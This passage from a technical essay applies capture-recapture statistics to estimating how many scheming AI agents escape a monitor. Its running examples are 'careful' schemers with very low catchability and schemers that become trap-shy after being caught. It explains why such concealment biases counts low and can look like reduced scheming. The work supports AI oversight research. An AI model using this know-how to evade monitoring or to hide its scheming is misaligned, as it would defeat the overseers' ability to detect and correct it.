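The removal estimator does not correct for heterogeneity. In the earlier example of 1,000 schemers, 100 are careless, with p = 0.5, and 900 are careful, with p = 0.02. The first pass should catch 68. The second should catch 25 new careless schemers and 17.64 new careful ones, or 42.64 in total. The removal estimate is then 68² / (68 − 42.64), or about 182, the same as the Lincoln-Petersen estimate. First captures fall mainly because about half of the careless schemers have already been caught, but the fall looks like depletion of the whole population.

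The removal estimator may do worse than methods built for heterogeneity. When Otis and colleagues applied it to simulated data for a population of 400 animals, its estimates averaged 258, compared with 331 for the jackknife on the same population.

Now suppose that the careless schemers become trap-shy after capture, while the careful ones don't change. With c = 0.1 for the careless group, the second pass recaptures 5 of them and 0.36 careful schemers. Its total catch is 48, so the Lincoln-Petersen estimate is 68 × 48 / 5.36, or about 609. This is much closer to 1,000 than 182 was, but only because the errors from heterogeneity and trap-shyness partly cancel. How close the estimate gets to the truth depends on how strong the trap-shyness happens to be:

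| Catchability of careless schemers after capture | Expected recaptures on second pass | Lincoln-Petersen estimate | Removal estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (no response) | 25.4 | 182 | 182 |
| 0.1 | 5.4 | 609 | 182 |
| 0.05 | 2.9 | 1,082 | 182 |
| 0.02 | 1.4 | 2,200 | 182 |

Correcting for the response to capture can make the estimate worse. With c = 0.1, model Mb estimates p at 0.37 and c at 0.08, which correctly suggests that capture makes schemers much harder to catch again. The textbook remedy is to switch to the removal estimator, which lowers the estimate from 609 to 182. The switch removes the error that was pushing the estimate up but leaves the larger error that was pulling it down.

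### Model Mbh

Model Mbh allows for both problems. Each individual i has its own first-capture probability pᵢ and its own recapture probability cᵢ, so some may become trap-shy while others become trap-happy. A population of N individuals then has 2N + 1 unknowns, too many to estimate separately. The statistician K. H. Pollock, who introduced the model in his doctoral dissertation, treated the pairs (pᵢ, cᵢ) as random draws from a common distribution.

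Otis and colleagues built the generalized removal estimator on this, and it still uses only first captures. Trappers tend to catch the easy individuals first, so the average catchability of those still uncaught falls as the study goes on. For the 1,000 schemers, this average is 0.068 on the first pass, 0.046 on the second and 0.033 on the third, and it settles near 0.02. Giving every occasion its own average would mean estimating t + 1 unknowns, including N, from only t counts, so the estimator assumes that the average stops changing at some point.

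The analyst uses a series of tests to find the occasion from which the average capture probability can be treated as constant. The first test is of the ordinary removal model, which uses the same average for every occasion. If it fits badly, the analyst gives the first occasion its own average and holds the rest equal, then gives each of the first two its own, and so on until the fit is acceptable. Otis and his co-authors reject a fit at the 20 per cent significance level, which rejects models more readily than the usual 5 per cent, because they consider it a serious error to accept a model that is too simple.

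With ten passes over the 1,000 schemers, the ordinary removal model gives an estimate of about 315 from the expected counts. The estimate rises to 350 when the first pass has its own average capture probability, to 398 when the first two do and to about 538 when the first four do. It would keep rising towards 1,000 if the analyst could discard every pass on which the monitor still catches careless schemers for the first time. But on the passes that remain, first captures fall by only 2 per cent per pass, from about 16 to about 15 over the last few. Chance alone would move these counts by about 4 in either direction, so the analyst would have no usable trend and would often get an infinite estimate.

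In the monograph's simulations, the generalized removal estimator was 3 to 15 per cent too low for all but one of the populations tested. For the exception, a population of 400 in which half the animals were almost impossible to trap, its estimates averaged 247. Its 95 per cent confidence intervals contained the true number only about half the time. Otis and his colleagues still considered Mbh one of their most realistic and useful models. Its accuracy depends on few individuals having a first-capture probability below about 0.05, a condition that an elusive majority would violate.

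Even in ordinary field data, the estimate can depend on how many early nights are allowed to have a different capture probability. Over seven nights in Curlew Valley, Utah, trappers caught 55 pocket mice, with 23, 9, 3, 5, 6, 6 and 3 first captures on successive nights. The tests selected the version in which only the first night differs, which gives an estimate of 77 mice, with a 95 per cent interval of 28 to 126. Letting the first two nights differ gives no valid estimate, because first captures over the remaining nights don't fall enough. Letting the first three nights differ gives 67 mice, and letting the first four differ gives 59.

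Norris and Pollock returned to model Mbh in 1995, with each animal's probabilities of first capture (p) and recapture (c) drawn from an unknown joint distribution. Modelling the two probabilities together can make recaptures informative again. If animals that are easy to catch the first time also tend to be easy to recapture, the spread in recapture rates gives some information about the spread in p. But the relationship between p and c can be estimated only from animals that have been caught. If careless schemers become trap-shy and careful ones do not, a low recapture rate could come from either kind.

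### Adding variation over time

A monitoring programme would probably need a model with time variation as well. The full model, Mtbh, gives each individual a separate first-capture probability on every occasion and a recapture probability on every occasion after the first. That makes (2t − 1)N + 1 unknowns, or 19,001 for 1,000 schemers and ten passes. Otis and colleagues noted that an analyst could in theory reduce this number by assuming a particular family of distributions for the probabilities. They thought the assumptions and computation required would make the results useless in practice, so they offered no estimator and advised redesigning the study if the data seemed to need this model.

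Later work gets an estimate by restricting how the effects combine. A common restriction is that capture multiplies catchability by the same factor φ on every occasion, so that c = φp. Otis and colleagues had already shown that this makes N identifiable in model Mtb, the version without heterogeneity, given at least three occasions. They chose not to use it because they saw no good reason to expect a constant ratio for all animals and occasions. *Estimation of Population Size with Heterogeneous Catchability and Behavioural Dependence* (2021) describes the same assumption for three overlapping lists of patients.

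With only two lists the factor has to come from somewhere else. *On the Estimation of Homogeneous Population Size in a Complex Dual-record System* (2014) uses the same multiplier for surveys of people, whom it calls "recapture prone" if φ is above 1 and "recapture averse" if φ is below 1. Take the two monitors that caught 40 and 30 schemers with 12 in common. The second monitor caught 12 of the 40 that the first had caught, so c is 0.3, and its hit rate for the others is 0.3/φ. It found 18 of those others, so there must be 18 / (0.3/φ), or 60φ, of them. The estimated total is

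N̂ = 40 + 60φ

The estimated total number of schemers is 100 if being caught by the first monitor doesn't change a schemer's chance of being caught by the second, 70 if it halves that chance, and 160 if it doubles it. The three counts fit all of these cases equally well.

Analysts can now estimate together how the chance of capture varies over time, in response to earlier capture, and between individuals. McClintock, Bailey and colleagues (2014), in *Probit models for capture–recapture data subject to imperfect detection*, did this with a Bayesian regression that also allows for mistaken identity. In DNA samples from black bears in Michigan, they found evidence of all three kinds of variation and of genotyping errors. This kind of regression makes the problem manageable by assuming a mathematical form for the effects, so its population estimate depends on that form also holding for individuals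 that were never caught.

### Lasting and short-lived responses

Model Mb treats the response to capture as permanent, which *Penalized empirical likelihood estimation and EM algorithms for closed-population capture-recapture models* (2022) calls an enduring response. The response can instead be short-lived, or ephemeral. In the simplest version, an animal's catchability depends only on whether it was caught on the previous occasion, so an animal that goes uncaught for one occasion is again as catchable as one that has never been caught.

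*Flexible behavioral capture-recapture modelling* (Alunni Fegatelli and Tardella, 2014) describes one intermediate version, which summarizes each individual's capture history as a score from 0 to 1 that gives recent captures more weight. An animal first caught on the third occasion has a score of 0.57 on the fourth. If it stays uncaught, the score falls to 0.27 on the fifth and 0.13 on the sixth. A logistic regression then estimates how strongly catchability depends on the score.

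How long the response lasts determines which captures help estimate N. If the response is permanent, only first captures help. If it lasts for one occasion, a recapture also helps when the animal was not caught on the previous occasion, because its catchability was then the same as that of an unmarked animal. This extra information makes infinite estimates rarer. In the 2012 simulations with p = 0.1, they occurred in 1.8 per cent of studies with a one-occasion response, compared with 19.5 per cent with a permanent one.

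An analyst who misjudges how long a response to capture lasts can get a very different population estimate. Alunni Fegatelli and Tardella fitted several models to data on Great Copper butterflies, using 45 individuals caught over eight occasions. A model that assumes equal catchability gives an estimate of 65 butterflies, and model Mb gives 67. A model with a one-occasion memory gives 96, and one with a two-occasion memory gives 176, with a 95 per cent interval from 78 to 896.

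The estimates rise because the response in the short-memory models is trap-happy. Under the one-occasion model, a butterfly caught last time has a probability of about 0.28 of being caught again, compared with about 0.08 for all the others. Butterflies that have never been caught are always in the second group, so there must be more of them than equal catchability would suggest. Butterflies may return to places with plenty of food, and researchers may return to places where they have found butterflies, so the response need not involve learning.

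Models with similar scores on the Akaike information criterion give very different population estimates, so measures of fit don't settle how many butterflies there were. The criterion rewards fit and penalizes extra parameters, and lower scores are better. The two-occasion model scores 326.3 and gives an estimate of 176. Adding a permanent response to it improves the score slightly, to 324.5, but lowers the estimate to 67. The model with the best score, 324.0, has a simplified three-occasion memory and gives an estimate of 90.

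How long an AI system's response to capture lasts probably depends on where the response is stored. Retraining changes a model's weights, so its effects could last as long as the model is in use. An agent that reads a warning mid-task may be more careful only until the session ends. If the same monitoring record contains both kinds of change, neither model Mb nor a short-memory model describes it correctly.

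### Populations that change during the study

The models so far assume a closed population, but developers keep releasing new systems and withdrawing old ones. For open populations, biologists often use the Jolly-Seber model, which estimates survival as well as population size. In *Effects of Permanent Trap Response in Capture Probability on Jolly-Seber Capture-Recapture Model*, Nichols, Hines and Pollock worked out how a permanent response to capture affects the model's estimates. They simulated populations of about 500 animals over ten sampling periods, with 80 per cent surviving from each period to the next and new arrivals replacing those lost.

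The direction of the bias is the same as in a closed population, and its size depends heavily on the initial catchability:

| Catchability before capture | Population estimate if capture lowers it by 0.1 | Population estimate if capture raises it by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 65% too high | 22% too low |
| 0.5 | 10% too high | 7% too low |
| 0.8 | 4% too high | 3% too low |

When capture lowered p from 0.2 to 0.05, the estimate was 182 per cent too high on average. The errors were also larger when the population turned over quickly, because more of its members were unmarked.

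Survival estimates had no such bias, because the Jolly-Seber model estimates survival only from marked animals, which all have the same catchability, c. Trap-shyness makes the survival estimates less precise because it leads to fewer recaptures, while trap-happiness makes them more precise. A monitoring team could therefore have a good estimate of how long flagged systems stay in use but a very poor one of how many schemers there are.

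Nichols and colleagues saw no obvious way to test for a permanent response with ordinary open-population data, since the standard tests use only marked animals. They suggested taking several samples close together within each main sampling period, such as on five consecutive nights every month. The population is nearly closed over those few nights, so an analyst can use closed-population models to compare the catchability of marked and unmarked animals. In each later month, the comparison should include only animals that were unmarked when trapping began that month, because the others may already have responded to an earlier capture.

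## Why the same data can fit very different population sizes

More data would reduce many estimation errors, but it can't remove the main one that heterogeneity causes. Under model Mh, with no restriction on how catchability varies, the population size, N, is not identifiable, because populations of different sizes can produce the same capture frequencies however large the study. Huggins (2001) concluded in *A note on the difficulties associated with the analysis of capture-recapture experiments* that N can't be identified without extra conditions on catchability. The wildlife statistician William Link (2003) argued in *Nonidentifiability of population size from capture-recapture data with heterogeneous detection probabilities* that even very large samples would not distinguish between reasonable models that give quite different population sizes.

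### Individuals with almost no chance of capture

The obvious case is a group with p = 0, which never appears in the record. Link (2004), in *Individual heterogeneity and identifiability in capture–recapture models*, notes that analysts usually dismiss this case by saying they are estimating only the observable part of the population.

Excluding p = 0 doesn't help much, because p can still be tiny. If a population included 10,000 schemers with p = 0.00001, four passes would together catch 0.4 schemers on average. Huggins therefore considered a stronger condition, that every individual's chance of being caught during the study is at least some fixed minimum, but left open whether this was enough.

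Link found a counterexample with six capture occasions. In one population, catchability is spread evenly between 0.0085 and 0.76. The other has three classes, with catchabilities of about 0.16, 0.45 and 0.69. Every individual in both has at least a 5 per cent chance of being caught over the six occasions, and among those caught, the expected proportions caught once, twice and so on are identical. If the study catches 100 individuals, about 22 remain uncaught in the first population and about 15 in the second.

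### Two populations with one record

A second example, from Link's reply to Holzmann, Munk and Zucchini's *On Identifiability in Capture–Recapture Models* (2006), has a larger gap and simpler numbers. Applied to schemers, it compares two populations over four passes. The first has 256 schemers in two classes, three quarters with p = 1/4 and one quarter with p = 3/4. The second has 384 schemers whose catchabilities follow a beta distribution with parameters 1/2 and 3/2. This smooth curve is highest near zero and falls all the way to p = 1. Their average catchability is 1/4, and about 28 per cent of them have p below 0.05.

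| Expected number over four passes | Two classes | Beta distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Caught once | 84 | 84 |
| Caught twice | 54 | 54 |
| Caught three times | 36 | 36 |
| Caught four times | 21 | 21 |
| All caught | 195 | 195 |
| Never caught | 61 | 189 |
| True population | 256 | 384 |

The capture frequencies are in the proportions 28:18:12:7 in both columns, but the second population is 50 per cent larger than the first. The monitor has caught 76.2 per cent of the first population and 50.8 per cent of the second.

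Any estimator based on these frequencies gives the same answer for both populations, so it must be wrong about at least one. The exact version of Chao's lower bound gives 244 and the first-order jackknife gives 258. The jackknife would look very accurate if it were tested only on the first population.

Making both populations a hundred times larger would leave the proportions unchanged. A fifth pass would make the expected frequencies differ, but by less than 4 schemers in every row, which is well within chance variation for populations of this size.

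### The moment condition

The two columns agree because the data depend on catchability only through a few averages. An individual with catchability p has probability pᵏ of being caught on all of k particular occasions. The average of pᵏ over the population is the kth moment of the distribution of catchability, so multiplying it by the population size N gives the number of individuals expected to be caught on all k occasions.

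The first four moments are 3/8, 3/16, 15/128 and 21/256 for the two-class population, and 1/4, 1/8, 5/64 and 7/128 for the beta population. Multiplying the first set by 256 and the second by 384 gives the same four numbers:

- 96 schemers caught on any one given pass
- 48 caught on both of two given passes
- 30 caught on all of three given passes
- 21 caught on all four

These numbers determine every row of the table down to the total caught. For instance, of the 30 schemers caught on a given three passes, 21 were also caught on the fourth, which leaves 9 caught on those three alone. There are four ways to choose three passes out of four, so 36 schemers should have exactly three captures.

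N itself would be the term before 96 in this sequence, the number of schemers "caught on all of no passes", which is everybody. The record never supplies that term. With t occasions, two distributions G and H give the same expected proportions if their first t moments satisfy

mₖ(G) = A × mₖ(H) for k = 1, …, t

for some constant A. In the example A is 3/2. Link had used this condition to build his counterexamples, and Holzmann and colleagues proved that every counterexample must satisfy it.

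Each extra occasion adds another moment to match, but Link also constructed an example that matches nine. He started with catchability spread evenly from 0 to 1 and found a second distribution whose first nine moments are all 14/15 as large. If nine occasions catch 900 individuals, the even spread implies that 100 are missing, and the second distribution implies 171. The second distribution is a strange-looking polynomial that nobody would think of fitting, but Link's point is that catchability in a real population may still follow it.

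### Identifiable within a family

Holzmann and his co-authors used the moment condition to defend models of heterogeneity. N is identifiable if the analyst assumes that catchability follows a distribution from a family in which no two members have proportional moments. They proved that beta distributions qualify if there are at least three occasions. A population of at most m classes, each with its own catchability, qualifies if and only if 2m ≤ t.

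The second limit comes from the number of unknowns. A model with m classes has m catchabilities and m − 1 independent shares of the population, or 2m − 1 unknowns, while t capture occasions supply only t − 1 independent proportions. Two classes therefore need at least four occasions. *On the Nonidentifiability of Population Sizes* (Mao, 2008) gives an example with three occasions, using a real data set in which 187 individuals were caught once, 56 twice and 28 three times. A two-class model fits these counts perfectly with 209, 234, 263 or 297 individuals never caught, depending on the catchability assumed for one of the classes.

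Four or more passes would therefore be enough for the 1,000 careless and careful schemers, if the analyst somehow knew that there were only two classes. But identifiability means only that unlimited data would determine the population size. The earlier populations of 1,000 and 200 schemers also have two classes each, so they are identifiable in theory, but their expected counts over ten passes were so similar that an analyst with data from one study could not tell them apart.

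Link accepted the theorem in his reply but argued that it offered little reassurance. Analysts usually choose a family for convenience, not because they know anything about the shape of the distribution. N is identifiable within the beta family and within the two-class family, but his four-occasion example takes one distribution from each, and the two fit equally well. Comparing families by a measure of fit such as the Akaike information criterion therefore does not solve the problem.

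Two families of distributions can also imply very different population sizes when their predictions are nearly, but not exactly, the same. Link compared a beta distribution with a logit-normal one, in which the log odds of capture are normally distributed. Over seven occasions, the expected proportions differ by at most 0.003, so an analyst would probably need tens of thousands of caught individuals to see the difference. Yet the individuals caught make up 61 per cent of the population under one model and 44 per cent under the other.

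Holzmann and his colleagues had suggested that analysts who don't want to assume a family of distributions might prefer a nonparametric method such as the jackknife. Link objected that the jackknife also makes an assumption, though a less visible one, because it requires the shortfall in the number caught to follow a series in 1/t, 1/t² and so on. Populations with a fixed number of classes don't satisfy this assumption, because their shortfall shrinks exponentially. Beta distributions satisfy it only if their first parameter is a whole number, a restriction with no biological basis. With many occasions, the jackknife amounts to drawing a polynomial curve through f₁, f₂ and the next few frequencies and extending it to f₀. The second-order version draws a straight line and predicts 2f₁ − f₂. This may work well in practice, but the data contain no evidence that the curve continues in the same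 way to zero.

### Using the total as well as the proportions

The probability of a capture record has two factors. The first, called the conditional likelihood, is the probability of the observed proportions among the individuals caught. The second is the probability of catching that many individuals from a population of size N. Link's argument concerns the first factor. Farcomeni and Tardella (2009), in *Identifiability of Population Size from Capture-Recapture Data with Heterogeneous Detection Probabilities*, called his conclusion overstated and proved that N and the first t moments are identifiable when both factors are used.

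In the example, populations of 256 and 384 schemers can fit the same data because the expected total caught is 195 for both. The standard deviation of the total does differ, at about 6.8 for the smaller population and 9.8 for the larger one. Many studies of populations of the same size and kind would show which standard deviation was correct, but one study produces a single total, which gives almost no information about spread.

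Farcomeni and Tardella (2012), in *Identifiability and inferential issues in capture-recapture experiments with heterogeneous detection probabilities*, tested the idea by simulating studies of these two populations and picking whichever of the two had the higher full likelihood. They picked correctly in 76 per cent of studies when the true population size was 256 but in only 41 per cent when it was 384, compared with the 50 per cent expected from random guessing in both cases.

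Link pointed out to Farcomeni and Tardella that a real analyst would not know that N was either 256 or 384. If N can take any value, the full likelihood is higher for the two-class model whatever the data, because that model implies that the study caught a larger share of the population. They reported the objection and largely conceded it. In their 2012 paper, they prove that, as the population grows, the full-likelihood estimate approaches the lowest population size consistent with the data rather than the true one.

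In *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation*, Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021) consider the usual definition of identifiability misleading here, because the analyst must estimate both N and the chance of being missed from one total. They argue that every estimate depends on an untestable assumption linking the individuals never caught to those who were, and that analysts should state this assumption openly.

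For example, four lists together record 4,400 civilian deaths in the Kosovo war of 1999. Two of them, from refugee interviews by the American Bar Association and Human Rights Watch, contain 1,528 and 685 deaths, with 108 in common. If these two lists are independent, the Lincoln-Petersen formula gives 9,691 deaths. The original analysis instead assumed that there was no "highest-order interaction" among the four lists, which gives an estimate of 16,941. With two lists, this assumption is the same as independence. With three, it means that the association between any two is the same among people on the third list as among people missing from it. With four, it concerns ratios of odds ratios, which hardly anybody could judge from knowledge of the war.

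Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues find independence more plausible, since the two organisations worked separately and interviewed in similar places. They also test how much the estimate depends on this assumption. It would rise to 12,942 if the odds of being on the Bar Association's list were 30 per cent lower for deaths that Human Rights Watch had missed. They advise publishing no estimate when no assumption can be defended. *Estimation of population size based on capture recapture designs* recommends an assumption that the study's design guarantees. Thoroughly investigating randomly chosen agents, as in the earlier example, would come close to providing that guarantee.

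### A lower bound without an upper bound

Link had written that, without strong assumptions, we can learn "essentially nothing" from the capture frequencies about the number never caught. Mao called this too pessimistic, because for any set of expected proportions there is a smallest population that could have produced them. In Link's example it is the two-class population of 256, so an analyst who knew the proportions exactly could rule out anything smaller. Chao's formula gives a slightly weaker lower bound of 244.

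There is no matching upper bound. Adding the 10,000 schemers with p = 0.00001 to either population would change the expected counts by less than one. An analyst can set an upper limit only by assuming a minimum catchability, which has to come from outside the data. For example, if every schemer has at least a 5 per cent chance of being caught during the study, the population can be at most 20 times the expected number caught.

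Mao thinks a lower bound is often useful by itself. If a study had found 20,000 people in Los Angeles who inject drugs, knowing with 95 per cent confidence that there were at least 30,000 would help health officials plan better. A developer could likewise use a lower bound to justify a larger investigation, but not to argue that few schemers remain.

Even the lower bound can be hard to estimate. In simulations with populations of 100, Farcomeni and Tardella found that estimates from the conditional likelihood were practically infinite in 6 to 38 per cent of studies, depending on the distribution of catchability. The full likelihood reduced that share to at most 5 per cent, so their method is useful for estimating the bound, though not N. All of these bounds, like Chao's, can exceed the true population if capture makes individuals trap-shy.

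### Counting only those above a threshold

Johndrow, Lum and Manrique-Vallier (2016), in *Estimating the observable population size from biased samples*, propose estimating only the number of individuals whose chance of being caught at least once during the study exceeds a chosen threshold α.

Their reason is that rarely caught individuals make the estimate unstable. Suppose an analyst knew the chance P that each caught individual had of being caught during the study. The natural estimate of N would count each of them as 1/P individuals. Somebody with P = 0.01 would stand for 100, so one lucky capture would change the estimate by 100. The mean squared error of this estimate is

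N × (average of 1/P − 1)

which is infinite if, for instance, P is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Counting only individuals with P above α limits the error to at most Nα × (1/α − 1), where Nα is the number of such individuals. In practice the analyst has to estimate P as well, which makes matters worse.

Johndrow and his co-authors simulated four lists drawn from populations of 2,000, with three different distributions of catchability. They fitted three models that assume a particular shape for that distribution and a flexible Bayesian model that does not. The flexible model's root mean square error was 797 for the whole population, but between 121 and 211 when it estimated only the people above catchability thresholds from 0.05 to 0.25. When the other models assumed the wrong shape, in most cases their 95 per cent intervals for N missed the true value in nearly every simulation. The flexible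 model's intervals almost always contained it, but they were often extremely wide.

The researchers also reanalysed a well-known study that caught 68 snowshoe hares over six occasions. Earlier models of heterogeneity had given estimates from 76 to 92. The threshold estimates were about 80 for every α the researchers used.

This method is stable because it leaves out the individuals that Johndrow and colleagues call "nearly invisible". They expect scientists to accept this, since most already accept estimates that exclude the completely invisible. That seems reasonable for hares, but it is a serious drawback for schemers. With ten passes, a careful schemer with p = 0.02 has an 18 per cent chance of being caught at least once. If p falls to 0.002, the chance is 2 per cent. If the method excludes schemers whose chance is below 5 per cent, this change would cut the population to be counted from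 1,000 to 100, even though all 900 careful schemers were still there. A developer that followed this number over time could mistake better concealment for a 90 per cent reduction in scheming.

The count also depends on the length of the study. With 26 passes instead of ten, the same 900 schemers would again be just above the threshold.

### Measuring what makes individuals hard to catch

Link ended his 2006 reply by recommending that researchers measure the causes of heterogeneity and control for them as covariates. For AI agents, these might include the model version, the type of task and the amount of written reasoning.

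Das, Kennedy and Jewell (2021), in *Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size*, require two lists to be independent only among individuals with the same covariates. In their illustration, two regions have equal populations. People in region A have a 90 per cent chance of being on the first list and a 10 per cent chance of being on the second, and in region B the chances are reversed. Half of all people are on the first list, but only 18 per cent of those on the second list are also on the first. With 500 people in each region, each list would have 500 names, with 90 in common, and the Lincoln-Petersen estimate would be 2,778. Estimating each region separately would give the correct answer of 500 for each. In region A, for example, the lists would have 450 and 50 names, with 45 in common.

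With many covariates, or continuous ones, few individuals share exactly the same values. Das and colleagues therefore use flexible methods, such as machine learning, to estimate how the chance of capture varies with the covariates, and count each caught individual as one divided by its estimated chance. Every combination of covariates must have some chance of appearing on both lists. If no agent of a certain type appears on both, the monitors can't estimate from the data how many agents of that type they have missed.

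Covariates also have to be recorded. Dulce Rubio, Kennedy and Jewell (2026), in *Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates*, extend the approach to incomplete records and apply it to three lists of deaths in Gaza between October 2023 and June 2024. They estimate 59,441 deaths, with a 95 per cent interval of 50,708 to 68,173, about 26 per cent above the official figure. Their method assumes that, given the information on record, whether a covariate is missing does not depend on its value. It also assumes no highest-order interaction between the lists among people with the same covariates. This second assumption is still untestable, but using covariates makes it easier to believe.

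For hidden schemers, the measurements would have to be extremely accurate. Two passes over the 100 careless and 900 careful schemers gave an estimate of 182. Suppose a recorded trait classifies 80 per cent of each kind correctly. Estimating the two recorded groups separately and adding the results gives about 207. If the trait is right 99 per cent of the time, the total is still only about 653, because the group recorded as careful contains one careless schemer among 891 careful ones, and that one schemer accounts for two fifths of the group's expected recaptures.

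## Trials on populations of known size

Nobody can check an estimate of hidden schemers against the true number, but researchers have checked capture-recapture estimates for a few animal populations whose size they knew, either because they had counted the animals before trapping began or because they removed every one afterwards. These trials show how large the errors are when the differences in catchability are real.

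### Rabbits in a pen

Edwards and Eberhardt (1967) put 135 wild cottontail rabbits into a rabbit-proof enclosure, gave them four days to settle and then set live traps for 18 nights in a row. They caught 76 different rabbits, 43 of them once, 16 twice and 17 more often. The other 59 never entered a trap.

Chao compared several estimates from this record:

| Method | Estimate (true number 135) | 95% interval |
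|---|---|---|
| Equal catchability, two versions | 96 and 97 | |
| Geometric series, two versions | 136 and 164 | |
| Third-order jackknife | 159 | 116 to 202 |
| Interpolated jackknife | 142 | 112 to 172 |
| Chao's formula | 134 | 103 to 202 |

The geometric series assumes that each capture frequency is a fixed fraction of the one before it, and extends the pattern back to f₀. Chao's formula came within one rabbit of the true number, but partly by luck. It would have given 149 if 12 rabbits had been caught exactly twice instead of 16, with the other counts unchanged.

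In a second cottontail trial, Brady and Pelton (*A Comparison of Some Census Techniques for the Cottontail Rabbit*, 1976) stocked two enclosures with rabbits at known densities. A method of Eberhardt's gave estimates about twice as high as those from three more conventional methods. It tended to overestimate but was consistently the most accurate of the four.

Otis and colleagues ran the 1967 record through their program CAPTURE, which tests the data and selects a model. It selected Mt, in which catchability varies only with the occasion, and gave an estimate of 76 rabbits with an interval of 75 to 77, which implied that the traps had caught every rabbit. The nightly counts in the monograph give about 96 under Mt, so the program probably made a numerical error as well as choosing a poor model. Its closure test also suggested that the population had changed during the study, although the rabbits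 were in a pen. Otis and colleagues attributed this result to a drop in catches over the last nine nights. They thought no good estimator existed for data of this quality, because the average rabbit had less than a 6 per cent chance of capture on any night.

### Edinburgh's taxis

Carothers (1973) used Edinburgh's 420 taxis as his population. For ten consecutive days, observers recorded the taxis that passed chosen points. Under scheme A they moved to new points every day and varied the time of day, while under scheme B they kept to the same points.

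The table gives the ten-day results. The jackknife figures come from Otis and colleagues, and the other estimates follow from the capture frequencies they print.

| | Scheme A, moving observers | Scheme B, fixed stations |
|---|---|---|
| Different taxis seen | 283 | 241 |
| Taxis never seen | 137 | 179 |
| Never seen, if all were equally catchable | 118 | 126 |
| Estimate assuming equal catchability (M0) | 369 | 289 |
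| Jackknife | 471 (418 to 524) | 365 (325 to 406) |
| Chao's formula | 407 (364 to 474) | 322 (290 to 373) |

The taxis were not equally catchable, even though taxis don't hide from observers. Observers at fixed stations missed 53 more cabs than chance would explain, presumably because some drivers seldom worked near the stations. Moving the observers removed much of this inequality but not all, and Carothers concluded that equal catchability is an unattainable ideal in natural populations. The intervals from both heterogeneity methods contain the true total of 420 when the observers moved, but neither does when they stayed at fixed stations. A monitor that always inspects the same kinds of task has the same weakness as the fixed stations, and a better formula only partly corrects for it.

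Chao also analysed 14 smaller subsets of the taxi data, each with five occasions and between 76 and 187 different cabs. The jackknife estimates ranged from 192 to 407 and averaged 285. Chao's estimates ranged from 253 to 691 and averaged 399, much closer to the true total of 420, but any single estimate could be far off. In the subset that gave 691, observers had seen 78 taxis once and only five twice, and the 95 per cent interval ran from 323 to 1,626. The jackknife estimate for the same subset was 233, with an interval of 190 to 276.

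Only one of the 14 jackknife intervals contained the true number. Chao's intervals were wider, and 13 of them contained it when she calculated them on a logarithmic scale. The subsets all describe the same taxis, so they are not 14 independent trials.

### How often the intervals contain the true number

A 95 per cent interval should contain the true number in 95 per cent of studies, and the share that actually does is called its coverage. Measuring coverage takes many repetitions, so Chao simulated 100 studies for each of eight populations, with five, seven and ten occasions. The table gives her full results for the 400 individuals split between p = 0.02 and p = 0.08:

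| Occasions | Jackknife, average estimate | Jackknife coverage | Chao's formula, average estimate | Coverage of Chao's interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 229 | 0% | 405 | 95% |
| 7 | 310 | 17% | 357 | 91% |
| 10 | 340 | 70% | 355 | 88% |

A few studies with very few double captures inflated the average of 405. The expected counts for five occasions give only about 355.

With five occasions, the jackknife's coverage was zero in all six populations whose average catchability was 0.05. Otis and his colleagues had found coverage ranging from 0 to 87 per cent in their own simulations. They advised treating the intervals as unreliable unless a study had enough occasions and very few untrappable animals. Someone counting schemers can't check whether very few of them are untrappable.

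Chao's intervals performed well at first but got worse as data accumulated. Their coverage across the eight populations was 86 to 99 per cent with five occasions and 73 to 99 per cent with ten. In one population of 200, with catchability spread evenly from 0 to 0.2, coverage fell from 89 to 73 per cent and the average estimate fell from 184 to 173. Extra occasions narrowed the intervals without correcting the bias, so more of them missed the true size. By the tenth occasion the jackknife usually did better than Chao's formula, although its coverage was still only 50 to 87 per cent.

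### Animals that the traps missed

Greenwood, Sargeant and Johnson (1985), in *Evaluation of marked-recapture for estimating striped skunk abundance*, used radio transmitters rather than pens to establish how many skunks were in a North Dakota study area. The transmitters let them follow wild skunks that never entered a trap. There were 23 skunks in 1977 and 28 in 1978. Ten estimators gave broadly similar results, all too low, with the jackknife closest. The size of the error depended on how many skunks went untrapped, and these were mainly ones that spent little time in the study area.

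The skunk data also show how hard it would be to carry a correction from one study to the next. Males were easier to catch than females in 1977 but harder in 1978, so an analyst who used the 1977 difference to adjust the 1978 estimate would have adjusted it in the wrong direction.

Results were more encouraging for voles. *Evaluating Population-Size Estimators* (Manning and colleagues, 1995) compared 11 estimators in nine enclosures, each stocked with 30, 60 or 90 gray-tailed voles. After four trapping occasions, the most accurate and precise were the jackknife, Chao's estimator and Pollock and Otto's estimator for model Mbh. The jackknife and Chao's estimator became more reliable as the populations grew, while almost all the others became less reliable.

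In *Estimating the Abundance of Mouse Populations of Known Size*, Conn, Arthur and colleagues describe the trial closest to the problem of a mostly uncaught population. They let house mice breed in 12 pens, trapped each pen for four nights, then removed and counted every mouse, finding between 69 and 399 per pen. The traps had caught 107 of the 399 mice in the fullest pen. Models that used body length and weight as covariates estimated 294 mice in that pen, with a standard error of 193. Models that allowed for hidden classes of mice but used no covariates estimated 166, which was much further from the true number despite a smaller standard error of 32.

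The intervals from the covariate models contained the true number in ten of the 12 pens, and those from the models without covariates did so in nine. Some of the intervals that contained it were too wide to be much use. For one pen of 136 mice, the two estimates were 267 and 230, with standard errors of 257 and 367. These figures also depended on judgement, because Conn and colleagues discarded any model whose standard error exceeded 600.

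Each pen in this trial had 36 traps, so four nights could produce at most 144 captures, however many mice there were. In the six pens of the first experiment, catchability fell as the number of mice rose. A team monitoring AI systems would face the same limit if it could investigate only a fixed number of flagged agents, and it would catch the smallest share of schemers when scheming was most common.

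Conn and his co-authors also left mice shorter than about 55 millimetres out of the true number that the estimators had to match, because these mice hardly ever entered the traps until the final removal, which took up to 23 days. That was reasonable for testing estimators of catchable mice, but it means that the trial did not test the methods on the animals most like careful schemers.

### Letting the data choose the model

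When the true number is unknown, analysts usually choose an estimator by testing which model fits. *Empirical Evaluation of Several Population Size Estimates Applied to the Grey Squirrel* (Don, 1984) checked how well this works, using data from an earlier study of an English wood. Researchers there had marked 160 trapped squirrels and then shot 150, of which 103 carried marks. If marked and unmarked squirrels were equally likely to be shot, the population was about 233. Don used this figure as the benchmark and applied ten estimators to 13 partly overlapping sets of the trapping data.

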